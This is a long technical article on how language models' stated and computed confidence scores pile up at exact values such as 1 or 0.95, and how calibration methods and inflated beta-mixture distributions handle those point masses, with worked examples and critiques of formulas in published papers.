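In Dai and Wang's figures, GPT-5.2 has an atom of mass 0.421 at 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick has one of mass 0.356 at 0.90. For Qwen3-32B on SST-2, the atoms at 0 and 1 have zero mass, while the one at 0.95 has a mass above one half. Its eight atoms account for every reply, so the continuous part $G$ has zero weight.

One alternative is to treat each number as a rounded version of a continuous confidence, as researchers do with human surveys. A reply of 95 might then stand for any value from 92.5 to 97.5, so the atom at 0.95 would equal $G(0.975) - G(0.925)$. But a language model may not follow a consistent rounding rule. Qwen3-32B used 75 and 85 on SST-2 but never 80, which would be unlikely if it were rounding to the nearest 5. In the earlier example, greedy decoding printed 95 when the weighted average was 71.5,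 well outside the assumed interval.

The values where scores pile up also depend on the model and the scale, so it makes sense to count the exact values in new data before choosing a distribution. Averaging several sampled replies changes the count. When Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged four samples per question, the five most common values covered 45% of Qwen3-32B's scores instead of 92%. Those averages are closer to continuous, but they are a different score from the confidence stated in a single reply.

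A point mass at 1 does not imply one at 0, so a point mass at 0 needs separate evidence. Models rarely state low confidence in an answer they have just chosen, and a recorded 0 may stand for a missing value, as with log probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) could extract a confidence number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies to one SST-2 prompt. They excluded any combination of model, dataset and prompt for which extraction succeeded less than 80% of the time. If they had recorded each missing number as 0, that prompt would have produced a point mass of 0.998 at 0.

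## What calibration does to a point mass

Post-hoc calibration replaces each raw score with a corrected one. *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression* (2018) defines it as a function from the interval [0, 1] to itself that estimates the probability of the outcome given the score. Because a function gives one output for each input, answers with the same raw score get the same calibrated score, so calibration can move a point mass but can't split it. To separate tied answers, a method needs information besides the score, such as the subject of the question or the log probabilities of rival tokens.

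### The best value for an atom

Suppose a fraction $a$ of the answers in an atom are right and calibration gives them all the value $c$. Their average squared error is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

Only the second term depends on $c$, and it is 0 when $c = a$, so the best value for an atom is the accuracy of its answers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which reports the same data as Dai and Wang, gives 85% accuracy for the answers GPT-5.2 rated 95. On those figures, calibration should move GPT-5.2's atom from 0.95 to 0.85 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1 to 0.79, although other accuracies in the data look wrong.

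The accuracy of a large atom is easy to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson calibrated each model on 285 MMLU questions. If GPT-4o Mini gave a score of 1 on 45.7% of them, as it did on the test questions, its atom contained about 130 answers. If 90% of those were correct, the standard error of the estimated accuracy would be 2.6 percentage points. But many calibration methods don't estimate the atom's accuracy separately.

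### Temperature scaling and the logarithmic score

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature. For a score that is the probability of one of two outcomes, *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, gives the formula

$$c(p) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Temperature scaling can move an atom that lies strictly between 0 and 1. A temperature of 1.70 would move GPT-5.2's atom from 0.95 to 0.85, but it would also move any scores at 0.90 to 0.78, whether or not that matched their accuracy. Gemini's atom at 1 can't move, because the log-odds at $p = 1$ are infinite and remain infinite after division by any temperature, so $c(1) = 1$. Similarly, $c(0) = 0$.

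Calibrating the unrounded logits would solve this problem. With only two possible tokens and a temperature of 5, a logit gap of 17 gives a calibrated score of 0.968 and a gap of 23 gives 0.990. Both raw scores would be exactly 1 in float32, so using the logits splits the point mass as well as moving it.

A score of 1 can also make it impossible to choose the temperature in the usual way. Developers usually choose the temperature that minimises the average log loss, which is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. A wrong answer with $c = 1$ has a loss of $-\ln 0$, which is infinite, so one such answer makes the whole average infinite. Temperature scaling leaves the score at 1, so the average is infinite at every temperature and can't be used to choose between them.

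Software avoids the infinity by clipping, which replaces 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and 0 with $\varepsilon$ for a tiny $\varepsilon$. For example, the Python library `reliably` clips probabilities before taking logarithms for temperature scaling. The atom can then move, but its new position depends on $\varepsilon$. At a temperature of 5, the atom at 1 moves to 0.996 if $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ and to 0.962 if $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$.

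Fitting the atom can also distort the other scores. If 90% of the answers in the atom are right and $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, moving the atom to 0.90 takes a temperature of about 12.6, which would turn a raw score of 0.90 into 0.54.

Clipping can change which model has the lower log loss. Suppose one model scores 100 answers at 1 and gets 99 right, while another scores 100 answers at 0.9 and gets 90 right. The second model's log loss is 0.325. The first model's is 0.345 if $\varepsilon = 10^{-15}$ but 0.161 if $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$. If any answers scored at 1 are wrong, a reported log loss therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$. Squared error doesn't have this problem, because it is exactly 1 for a wrong answer scored at 1.

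Results for verbalised probabilities may depend on how they are transformed before calibration. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) asked three models to write a probability for every possible label of a text. Putting these probabilities into a softmax as if they were logits distorts them. With two labels, stated probabilities of 1 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.27 before any correction. The paper therefore takes the logarithm of each stated probability first. This removes the distortion, but a stated 1 with a 0 for every other label stays at 1.

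Scaling with a temperature of 1.65 lowered the ECE of the open model Mixtral 8x7B from 15.3% to 10.0%, and its log loss from 3.37 to 2.46, on a set of voice commands with 60 possible labels. Mixtral chose the wrong label for 31.1% of the commands. Unless it also gave low probabilities to many labels it chose correctly, its average loss on the wrong ones was about 10 before scaling, equivalent to a probability of about 0.00005 for the right label. The probabilities in the paper's examples are mostly round figures such as 0.99 and 0.05, but some are exactly zero, so the software probably replaced zeros with a tiny number. If so, part of the improvement in log loss comes from dividing the logarithm of that number by 1.65.

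### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the observed accuracy in its bin. Isotonic regression also uses observed accuracy, but it forms groups by merging neighbouring scores when the higher score has the lower accuracy. Both methods can handle a score of exactly 1 because neither takes a logarithm.

Suppose 100 answers have a score of 1 and 80 of them are right, while 50 have a score of 0.95 and 45 of them are right. Binning with a bin from 0.9 to 1 gives all 150 answers a calibrated score of 125/150, or 0.83. Isotonic regression gives the same result, because accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 as the score rises. Both methods move the point mass to 0.83 instead of its own accuracy of 0.80, and enlarge it from 100 answers to 150.

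If 95 of the 100 answers at 1 had been right, isotonic regression would give the two groups separate scores of 0.90 and 0.95, while the bin would give all 150 answers a score of 0.93. In both examples, a separate bin for the exact value 1 would give those answers a score equal to their own accuracy.

Using observed accuracy can also produce scores of exactly 1 again. If all 20 answers in an atom are right, both methods can return 1, and one wrong answer at that score in later data makes the log loss infinite. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the count, which gives 21/22, or about 0.95.

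### Logistic regression and the largest finite value

Logistic regression, called Platt scaling when used for calibration, fits $\sigma(\alpha p + \beta)$, where $p$ is the raw probability. A score of 1 is a valid input and becomes $\sigma(\alpha+\beta)$, but scores near 1 hardly differ as inputs. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the stated chance of error but changes $p$ by only 0.01.

Zellinger and Thomson spread these scores out before fitting the regression. For multiple-choice questions, they use the transform

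$$\xi(p) = \ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Each halving of $1-p$ now adds 0.69 to the input, so 0.98 becomes 3.91, 0.99 becomes 4.61 and 0.9999 becomes 9.21. A score of 1 becomes infinite. To fix this, they replace every infinite value with $\xi_{\max}$, the largest finite value in the training data, and then fit

$$\phi = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1\,\xi)$$

where $\phi$ is the calibrated confidence. The position of the atom therefore depends on the highest score below 1, which may come from a single question. The table shows the effect when the intercept $\beta_0$ stays at −0.5 and the slope $\beta_1$ at 0.3.

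| Largest raw score below 1 | $\xi_{\max}$ | Calibrated confidence at the atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.828 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.906 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 0.975 |
| 0.99999988 | 15.94 | 0.986 |

The last row is about the highest score below 1 that a float32 softmax denominator allows.

In practice, the coefficients would change too, because the regression would fit the new inputs. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit satisfies two equations over the training data:

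$$\sum_i (y_i - \phi_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i \xi_i\,(y_i - \phi_i) = 0$$

The first equation makes average calibrated confidence equal to overall accuracy. The second gives the most weight to answers with large $\xi$, so a large atom pulls the curve towards its own accuracy. But neither equation requires calibrated confidence to equal accuracy at the atom, and the two may differ there if the log-odds of being right aren't linear in $\xi$.

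Adding a third term to the regression, equal to 1 when the raw score is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, would make the atom's calibrated confidence equal its training accuracy, whatever value replaces infinity. This is because the term's coefficient adds a third equation, which requires the differences $y_i - \phi_i$ to sum to 0 within the atom. If every answer in the atom is right, the coefficient has no finite best value, so the regression needs a penalty or the imaginary answers described above.

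The replacement rule can also reverse the order of scores in new data. Suppose the largest finite training score is 0.9999 and a later question has a score of 0.999999. With the coefficients in the table, the later question gets a calibrated confidence of 0.975, while a question with a raw score of exactly 1 gets 0.906. Capping new values at $\xi_{\max}$ prevents the reversal, but it also adds more answers to the atom.

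The transform spreads scores out only if the raw scores vary. Zellinger and Thomson (2024) found that asking a model to reason before judging its TruthfulQA answer produced scores that clustered tightly near both ends, even after the transform. Without reasoning or examples in the prompt, the transformed scores had a single smooth peak and worked better for deciding which answers to withhold. However, reasoning made the yes/no judgements more accurate, at 79% against 73%.

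### The two-sided transform

For yes/no follow-up questions, raw scores can pile up at 0 as well as 1. Zellinger and Thomson print this transform:

$$\xi(p) = \begin{cases} \ln\frac{1}{1-p} & \text{if } p \ge \tfrac12 \\[4pt] \ln\frac{1}{p} & \text{if } p < \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

As printed, the transform gives $p$ and $1-p$ the same value. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 both become 2.30, so the regression can't distinguish a confident yes from a confident no. The transform also merges the atoms at 0 and 1, because it sends both to $+\infty$.

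The formula is probably a misprint. In the 2024 paper, which introduced the transform, the lower branch is $\ln 2 - \ln\frac{1}{p}$, so 0.1 becomes −1.61. This matches the paper's explanation that scores for "N" should become negative and scores for "Y" positive. The later paper also treats the smallest value "analogously" to the largest, which makes sense only if scores near 0 go to minus infinity. Zellinger's doctoral thesis, *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (2026), repeats the later formula without the minus sign.

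A smaller flaw in the 2024 formula is that the transform jumps at $p = 0.5$, where the upper branch equals 0.69 and the lower branch approaches 0. Subtracting $\ln 2$ from the upper branch as well would remove the jump and give $p$ and $1-p$ opposite values, which fits the paper's description of the function as symmetric around 0.5.

Readers may not be able to tell from ECE which version an experiment used. Suppose 100 answers have a P(True) of 1 and 90 are right, while another 100 have a P(True) of 0 and 20 are right. The version with the minus sign can give the groups scores of 0.90 and 0.20. The printed version has to give all 200 answers the same score, and the best choice is 0.55. ECE is 0 in both cases, but a single score of 0.55 can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The published code for the 2025 paper would show which version produced its results. The multiple-choice results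 aren't affected, because they use the one-sided transform.

### How much the transforms reduce ECE

Zellinger and Thomson fitted logistic regressions with and without the transforms for nine models on six benchmarks. With the transforms, test ECE was lower in 46 of the 54 combinations, unchanged in four and higher in four. For GPT-4o Mini on MMLU, ECE fell from 14.8% to 4.7%. The table compares this result with those of other models on the same questions.

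| Model | Raw scores of exactly 1 | ECE without transform | ECE with transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.1% | 10.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 11.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 45.7% | 14.8% | 4.7% |

ECE also fell sharply for models with almost no scores of exactly 0 or 1, so much of the benefit comes from spreading out scores that crowd near 1. The comparison doesn't test the rule for replacing infinite values. That would require trying several replacements with the same transform. The equal-count binning used for these figures also splits GPT-4o Mini's tied scores among several bins. Some regression software penalises steep slopes by default, which would disadvantage raw probabilities, because separating scores near 1 requires a very steep slope.

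The paper clearly shows a reduction, but its exact size is uncertain. The reported average of 28.2% is the mean of the six reductions in the "Average" row of the results table, and that row doesn't match the rows above it. Averaging the reductions for all 54 combinations gives about 37%. The introduction mentions ten models and the table lists nine, but a missing model can't explain the difference. The nine MMLU figures without the transform already add up to 89.6, which is more than the total of 79 required for ten models to average 7.9.

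The 2024 paper is weaker evidence. With 50 training questions from MMLU, the transform reduced ECE from 0.111 to 0.066 for the smallest Llama model, but the table's results are almost identical for models of very different sizes. In the table, 79.8% of the answers predicted to be right for the 405B model were right. That model answered 85.2% of MMLU questions correctly in the later paper, so predicting "right" every time would probably have done better.

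### Beta calibration and beta distributions

Beta calibration generalises several of these methods. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) gives its formula as

$$c(p) = \sigma\bigl(a\ln p - b\ln(1-p) + \gamma\bigr)$$

with $a$ and $b$ above 0 (the constant is $\gamma$ here because $c$ already stands for the calibrated score). Setting $a = b$ gives logistic regression on the log-odds, and setting $\gamma = 0$ as well gives temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$. If $a$ could be 0, the formula would become Zellinger and Thomson's one-sided method, with $b$ as the slope. With $a = b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, it leaves every score unchanged, an option that *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recommends for avoiding needless changes to scores that are already calibrated.

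Like temperature scaling, beta calibration leaves an atom at 1 in place, because the term $-b\ln(1-p)$ is infinite there. An atom at 0 also stays in place. The calibrated log-odds are approximately $\gamma - b\ln(1-p)$ near $p = 1$, where $\ln p$ is close to 0, and $\gamma + a\ln p$ near $p = 0$. According to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), plotting them against the original log-odds therefore gives roughly two straight lines that always meet at $p = 0.5$. In one of the paper's examples, the true curve bends elsewhere, and beta calibration does not capture the bend.

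The method's name comes from an assumption about the scores. Suppose the raw scores of right answers follow a beta distribution with density proportional to $p^{\alpha_1-1}(1-p)^{\beta_1-1}$, and those of wrong answers follow one with parameters $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of being right at a score of $p$ are

$$(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)\ln p + (\beta_1-\beta_0)\ln(1-p) + \text{constant}$$

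This is the beta calibration formula with $a = \alpha_1-\alpha_0$ and $b = \beta_0-\beta_1$. The two beta distributions justify the shape of the correction, but fitting estimates only $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$, by minimising log loss. The fitted function converts one score into another, whereas a beta distribution fitted to a model's scores describes how often different scores occur.

A beta distribution gives any single score a probability of 0, so the derivation doesn't apply to atoms. At an atom, Bayes' rule uses probabilities instead of densities. If 75% of all answers are right, and 55% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones score exactly 1, the chance that an answer with that score is right is

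$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.55}{0.75 \times 0.55 + 0.25 \times 0.18} \approx 0.90$$

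## A mixture of scaled beta distributions with masses at both ends

A beta distribution alone can't describe GPT-4o Mini's calibrated confidence on MMLU, because nearly half of the answers share one value. Zellinger and Thomson therefore add two point masses, one at the smallest calibrated confidence in the training data, $\phi_{\min}$, and one at the largest, $\phi_{\max}$. Between them they use a mixture (a weighted sum) of two beta distributions. They fit the combined distribution separately for each language model and benchmark. It describes only how often each confidence value occurs, not whether the answers are right.

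### The distribution function

Let $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ be the probabilities of the two atoms, and let $\pi$ be the weight of the first beta distribution. For a calibrated confidence $\phi$, define the scaled value

$$u = \frac{\phi - \phi_{\min}}{\phi_{\max} - \phi_{\min}}$$

which is 0 at the lower end and 1 at the upper end. The share of answers with a calibrated confidence at or below $\phi$ is then

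$$F(\phi) = w_{\min}\mathbf{1}[\phi \ge \phi_{\min}] + w_{\max}\mathbf{1}[\phi \ge \phi_{\max}] + (1 - w_{\min} - w_{\max})\bigl[\pi I_u(\alpha_1,\beta_1) + (1-\pi) I_u(\alpha_2,\beta_2)\bigr]$$

Here $I_u(\alpha,\beta)$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It equals 0 for $u < 0$ and 1 for $u > 1$.

Suppose the lower end is at 0.40 with a mass of 0.01, and the upper end is at 0.90 with a mass of 0.45. The remaining 0.54 belongs to the continuous part, which puts weight 0.6 on Beta(2,2) and 0.4 on Beta(5,1). Their cumulative distribution functions are $3u^2 - 2u^3$ and $u^5$.

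| Calibrated confidence | $u$ | Beta(2,2) | Beta(5,1) | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.179 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| Just below 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.550 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.65, for instance, the mixture equals 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.03125 = 0.3125, so $F$ is 0.01 + 0.54 × 0.3125 = 0.179. $F$ jumps from 0 to 0.01 at the lower end and from 0.55 to 1 at the upper end.

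The mean of a beta distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 0.5 for Beta(2,2) and 0.833 for Beta(5,1). The mean of $u$ in the continuous part is therefore 0.633, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.717. Adding the atoms gives the overall mean:

$$0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.90 + 0.54 \times 0.717 = 0.796$$

If the scores are calibrated, this language model should answer 79.6% of the questions correctly, because the average of calibrated scores equals the share of right answers. Accuracy of 79.6% would not prove calibration, since scores that are too high at the atom and too low elsewhere can still have the right average.

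### The normalising constant

Zellinger and Thomson give the beta density as $x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$, and Zellinger's thesis repeats this. The area under that curve is usually not 1, so the formula needs a constant. Schröder and Rahmann (2017) give the complete density in *A hybrid parameter estimation algorithm for beta mixtures*, a paper on fitting such mixtures to DNA data:

$$f(u;\alpha,\beta) = \frac{u^{\alpha-1}(1-u)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}$$

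The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers, with $\Gamma(k) = (k-1)!$ for a positive integer $k$. The densities in the example are $6u(1-u)$ for Beta(2,2) and $5u^4$ for Beta(5,1). Without the factors of 6 and 5, the areas under them would be 1/6 and 1/5, and $F$ would end at 0.557 instead of 1.

The constant matters even more for narrow distributions. For Beta(40,10), which peaks near 0.8, the constant is about $8 \times 10^{10}$, and omitting it would make that component almost vanish from the mixture. The omission is probably only notational, because standard statistical software includes the constant.

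Converting a density in $u$ to a density in $\phi$ also requires dividing by the width of the range. In the example the width is 0.5, so the continuous part has a density of 0.54 × 1.025 / 0.5 = 1.11 at a confidence of 0.65.

### Why the range is scaled

Calibrated confidence usually covers only part of the interval from 0 to 1. With the illustrative calibration coefficients used earlier (intercept −0.5, slope 0.3), the lowest raw score on a four-choice question, 0.25, becomes 0.398. A raw score of 1 becomes 0.906 if the largest training score below 1 is 0.9999. The ends in the example are close to these values.

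The calibrated scores in the example can only lie between 0.40 and 0.90, but an unscaled beta distribution would also assign probability to values outside that range. Scaling fixes this and puts the upper atom exactly where the continuous part ends. It also lets the same formula work for language models whose calibrated scores cover different ranges.

### Why there are two components

*Inflated Beta Distributions* (Ospina and Ferrari, 2007) combines a single beta distribution with point masses at 0 and 1. According to the paper, a beta density can be single-peaked, U-shaped, J-shaped, reverse J-shaped or flat. None of these shapes has both a broad hump in the middle and a separate peak near one end. A mixture of two beta distributions can have both, which is useful when a language model has moderate confidence on many questions and very high confidence on many others.

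In the example, the mixture's density rises all the way from the lower end to the upper end, but more slowly in the middle. If Beta(20,2) replaced Beta(5,1), the density would have two peaks, near confidences of 0.65 and 0.87.

### How the likelihood splits

The likelihood measures how well a set of parameter values accounts for the data. For a mixed distribution, each answer at an atom contributes that atom's probability, and every other answer contributes a density. Suppose $n_{\min}$ of the $n$ training answers are at the lower end, $n_{\max}$ are at the upper end and $m$ are between them. With the ends treated as known, Zellinger and Thomson's distribution implies the likelihood

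$$L = \underbrace{w_{\min}^{\,n_{\min}}\; w_{\max}^{\,n_{\max}}\,(1-w_{\min}-w_{\max})^{m}}_{\text{counting part}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\pi f(u_i;\alpha_1,\beta_1) + (1-\pi) f(u_i;\alpha_2,\beta_2)}{\phi_{\max}-\phi_{\min}}}_{\text{continuous part}}$$

The first part contains only the two masses, and the second contains only the five mixture parameters $\pi$, $\alpha_1$, $\beta_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$, so we can maximize each part separately. Ospina and Ferrari prove this separation for a single beta distribution, and the same algebra works for a mixture because the continuous part still doesn't contain the masses.

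Taking the logarithm of the counting part and setting its derivatives to 0 gives

$$\frac{n_{\min}}{w_{\min}} = \frac{n_{\max}}{w_{\max}} = \frac{m}{1-w_{\min}-w_{\max}}$$

so the best estimates are the observed shares, $n_{\min}/n$ and $n_{\max}/n$. With 300 answers, masses of 0.01 and 0.45 correspond to 3 and 135 answers, which leaves 162 for the continuous part. The variance of such a share is $w(1-w)/n$. This gives a standard error of 0.029 for the upper mass and 0.006 for the lower one, so the data determine the upper mass fairly precisely but leave the lower one very uncertain.

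Ospina and Ferrari use different parameters for the masses. Their $\alpha$ is the total probability of the two atoms, and their $\gamma$ is the upper atom's share of that total, so the example has $\alpha = 0.46$ and $\gamma = 0.978$. They describe the estimate of $\gamma$ as the proportion of zeros among the zeros and ones, but their formula gives the proportion of ones.

The masses can also depend on other information, such as the subject of a question. *Robust inference in inflated beta regression* (2026) describes regressions with a point mass at one end, in which the likelihood splits in the same way. An ordinary regression for a yes/no outcome estimates the probability of the point mass, and a beta regression uses only the remaining observations.

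### Fitting the two beta distributions

The continuous part is harder to fit because the data don't show which component each answer came from. If they did, let $z_i$ be 1 for an answer from the first component and 0 for one from the second. The likelihood for the scaled values and labels together would be

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} \bigl[\pi f(u_i;\alpha_1,\beta_1)\bigr]^{z_i}\,\bigl[(1-\pi) f(u_i;\alpha_2,\beta_2)\bigr]^{1-z_i}$$

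and each component could be fitted to its own answers. *Mean regression for (0,1) responses via beta scale mixtures* (2026) uses a likelihood of this form for a simpler mixture whose two components share a mean but differ in spread.

Zellinger and Thomson use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the labels and updating the parameters. The expectation step replaces each unknown label with the probability that the answer came from the first component, given the current parameters:

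$$r_i = \frac{\pi f(u_i;\alpha_1,\beta_1)}{\pi f(u_i;\alpha_1,\beta_1) + (1-\pi) f(u_i;\alpha_2,\beta_2)}$$

The table shows this step for three answers, using the example's values as the current parameters.

| Calibrated confidence | $u$ | $0.6 \times$ Beta(2,2) density | $0.4 \times$ Beta(5,1) density | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.576 | 0.003 | 0.994 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.125 | 0.878 |
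| 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.324 | 1.312 | 0.198 |

The maximisation step then updates the parameters. The new $\pi$ is the average of the $r_i$, or 0.690 if these three answers were the whole sample. For the first beta distribution, the step maximises the log-likelihood with each answer weighted by $r_i$, which requires solving

$$\psi(\alpha_1) - \psi(\alpha_1+\beta_1) = \frac{\sum_i r_i \ln u_i}{\sum_i r_i}, \qquad \psi(\beta_1) - \psi(\alpha_1+\beta_1) = \frac{\sum_i r_i \ln(1-u_i)}{\sum_i r_i}$$

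where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. The second component has the same equations with weights $1-r_i$. The equations have no closed-form solution, so software solves them numerically in every round.

Schröder and Rahmann replace these equations with a method based on the weighted mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ of the scaled values:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{s^2} - 1, \qquad \alpha = \mu\kappa, \qquad \beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$$

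The quantity $\kappa = \alpha + \beta$ measures precision, so a larger value means a narrower distribution. For the first component, the three answers have a weighted mean of 0.394 and a weighted variance of 0.0473. This gives $\kappa = 4.05$, so Beta(2,2) becomes Beta(1.59, 2.45). The same calculation with weights $1-r_i$ turns Beta(5,1) into Beta(4.54, 0.84). The two steps repeat until the parameters barely change.

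Zellinger and Thomson name the algorithm but don't say how they update the beta parameters. The likelihood-based update can't lower the likelihood from one round to the next. The moment-based update doesn't guarantee this, and Schröder and Rahmann had not established whether it always converges. They did prove that once it converges, the fitted mixture's mean equals the sample mean.

Counting the scores at each atom reproduces the atoms' contribution to the mean calibrated confidence, and moment-based updates reproduce the rest, so the fitted distribution has the same mean as the data. If the scores were calibrated with an unpenalised logistic regression, that mean would also equal the training accuracy. Likelihood-based updates match averages of logarithms instead, so the fitted mean can differ slightly from the accuracy.

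Schröder and Rahmann developed their method mainly because the likelihood equations fail when data contain exact zeros or ones, where $\ln x$ or $\ln(1-x)$ is infinite. Replacing 0 with a small number $\varepsilon$ avoids the infinity, but in their test with 10 zeros and 10 values from 0.01 to 0.10, the likelihood estimates depended strongly on $\varepsilon$. Removing the end points before fitting avoids this problem, because every remaining $u_i$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

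EM usually finds only a local maximum, so the result can depend on the starting values. *A novel family of beta mixture models* (2022), another paper on DNA data, groups the observations with k-means clustering, then sets the starting parameters from each group's mean and variance. A common precaution is to run EM from several random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

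### When a component collapses onto one answer

The solution with the highest likelihood can be useless. *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models* (2016) explains the problem for normal distributions. If one component is centred exactly on an observation and its variance shrinks towards 0, its density there grows without limit. The other component keeps the likelihood of the remaining data above 0, so the total likelihood also grows without limit. An exact match is possible because the algorithm sets the centre after the data are known and can use any observed value.

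*Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Mixture of von Mises-Fisher Distributions* (2020) proves a similar result for data that represent directions. Neither paper covers beta distributions, but the argument extends to them. For a component with mean $u_0$ and a large precision $\kappa$, the normal approximation gives a density at $u_0$ of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2\pi_c\,u_0(1-u_0)}}$$

where $\pi_c = 3.14159\ldots$ is the circle constant rather than the mixture weight. The density therefore has no upper limit as $\kappa$ grows.

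Suppose one component fits the example's 162 continuous answers reasonably well and has a density of 1 at $u = 0.5$, where one of the answers lies. Adding a narrow spike there with a weight of 1/162 slightly lowers the likelihood of the other 161 answers. The spike makes up for this loss once $\kappa$ exceeds about 120,000 (a standard deviation of 0.0014). Narrowing it further always raises the overall likelihood, although the spike describes only one answer.

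The moment-based update doesn't prevent this collapse. If nearly all of a component's weight is on one answer, the component's variance is close to 0 and $\kappa$ becomes very large. *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models* describes several remedies for normal mixtures: constraining the variances, adding a penalty for extreme values, or choosing the best local maximum with a finite likelihood. For beta mixtures, an upper limit on $\alpha + \beta$ would serve the same purpose as constraining the variance.

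Tied scores make a collapse more likely. If $k$ answers share a value inside the range, a spike on that value multiplies the likelihood by a factor that grows like $\kappa^{k/2}$. This matters for verbalised confidence, whose atoms are often inside the range. In Dai and Wang's figures, 42.1% of GPT-5.2's replies were 95, so about 126 of 300 replies would tie at that value. If the model also wrote higher numbers, 95 would be inside the range, and the distribution would need an additional atom there.

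### Problems with the estimated ends

Zellinger and Thomson set $\phi_{\min}$ and $\phi_{\max}$ to the smallest and largest calibrated confidence in the training data, then count the answers at each value to estimate the masses. At least one of the $n$ training answers is at each end, so each estimated mass is at least $1/n$, even if the true distribution has no point masses. With the 285 MMLU training questions, the lower bound is 0.35% at each end. This and the other consequences below follow from the estimation rule; the paper does not report them.

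A lower atom is unlikely on multiple-choice questions because the raw score can't be 0. A single answer at the lower end is therefore probably just the one with the smallest score in the sample. In the example, a mass of 0.01 means that three answers have exactly the same score, which suggests a real atom.

The upper atom usually contains at least one answer too many, because the answer whose finite value replaces the infinite ones has the same calibrated confidence as the exact 1s. If 134 of the 300 answers have a raw score of exactly 1, at least 135 are at $\phi_{\max}$. The extra answer hardly affects an atom this large, but it would double the estimated mass if only one answer had a score of 1.

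A simple correction is to keep an atom only if at least two answers share the end value. If no raw score is exactly 1, the largest calibrated value normally belongs to one answer, so the rule removes the upper atom. If any raw score is exactly 1, at least two answers share that value, so the rule keeps the atom.

The observed ends can also be too close together. If the example had no atom at 0.40, only its 162 continuous answers would determine the lower end. Few of these would be near 0.40, because the density falls to 0 there. The smallest would be about 0.426 on average, so the fitted range would start there instead of at 0.40.

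New answers can then fall outside the range. If scores have no atoms and the new answer comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any position in the order of all $n+1$ scores. The probability that it is the lowest or highest is

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

or 0.66% with 300 training answers. About 7 of 1,000 test answers would therefore be outside. The cumulative function is only slightly wrong there, but the fitted density is 0, so a single such answer makes the log-likelihood of the test data minus infinity.

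On multiple-choice questions, the calibration formula can also set the lower end. If the answer letters share all the probability and the slope is positive, a raw score of 0.25 gives the lowest possible calibrated confidence on a four-choice question. Capping new scores at $\phi_{\max}$ keeps them from exceeding the upper end.

*Simplex Clustering via sBeta with Applications to Online Adjustment of Black-Box Predictions* (2022) takes the opposite approach and stretches the beta distribution to run from $-\delta$ to $1+\delta$, slightly beyond the possible values, so that predictions of exactly 0 and 1 have finite logarithms. A similarly small margin beyond the observed ends would accommodate some new confidence scores, but it would leave a gap between the upper atom and the end of the continuous distribution, where the fit could assign probability to scores that never occur.

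### Nine parameters from about 300 answers

The full distribution has nine parameters: two ends, two masses and five for the mixture. Zellinger and Thomson estimate them from about 300 training answers per benchmark. The example, with 162 continuous answers, is a moderate case. GPT-4o Mini returned certainty on 76.2% of the TriviaQA test questions. If its rate on the training questions was similar, only about 71 answers were left to estimate the five mixture parameters.

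Zellinger and Thomson use the same answers to train the calibration and fit the score distribution. They consider separate data unnecessary because calibration models the chance that an answer is right given its score, while the distribution models only the scores. This is mostly convincing, since fitting the distribution doesn't use correctness. But the position of the upper atom depends on a single training score, and we can't tell from this fit how much that position would change with another sample.

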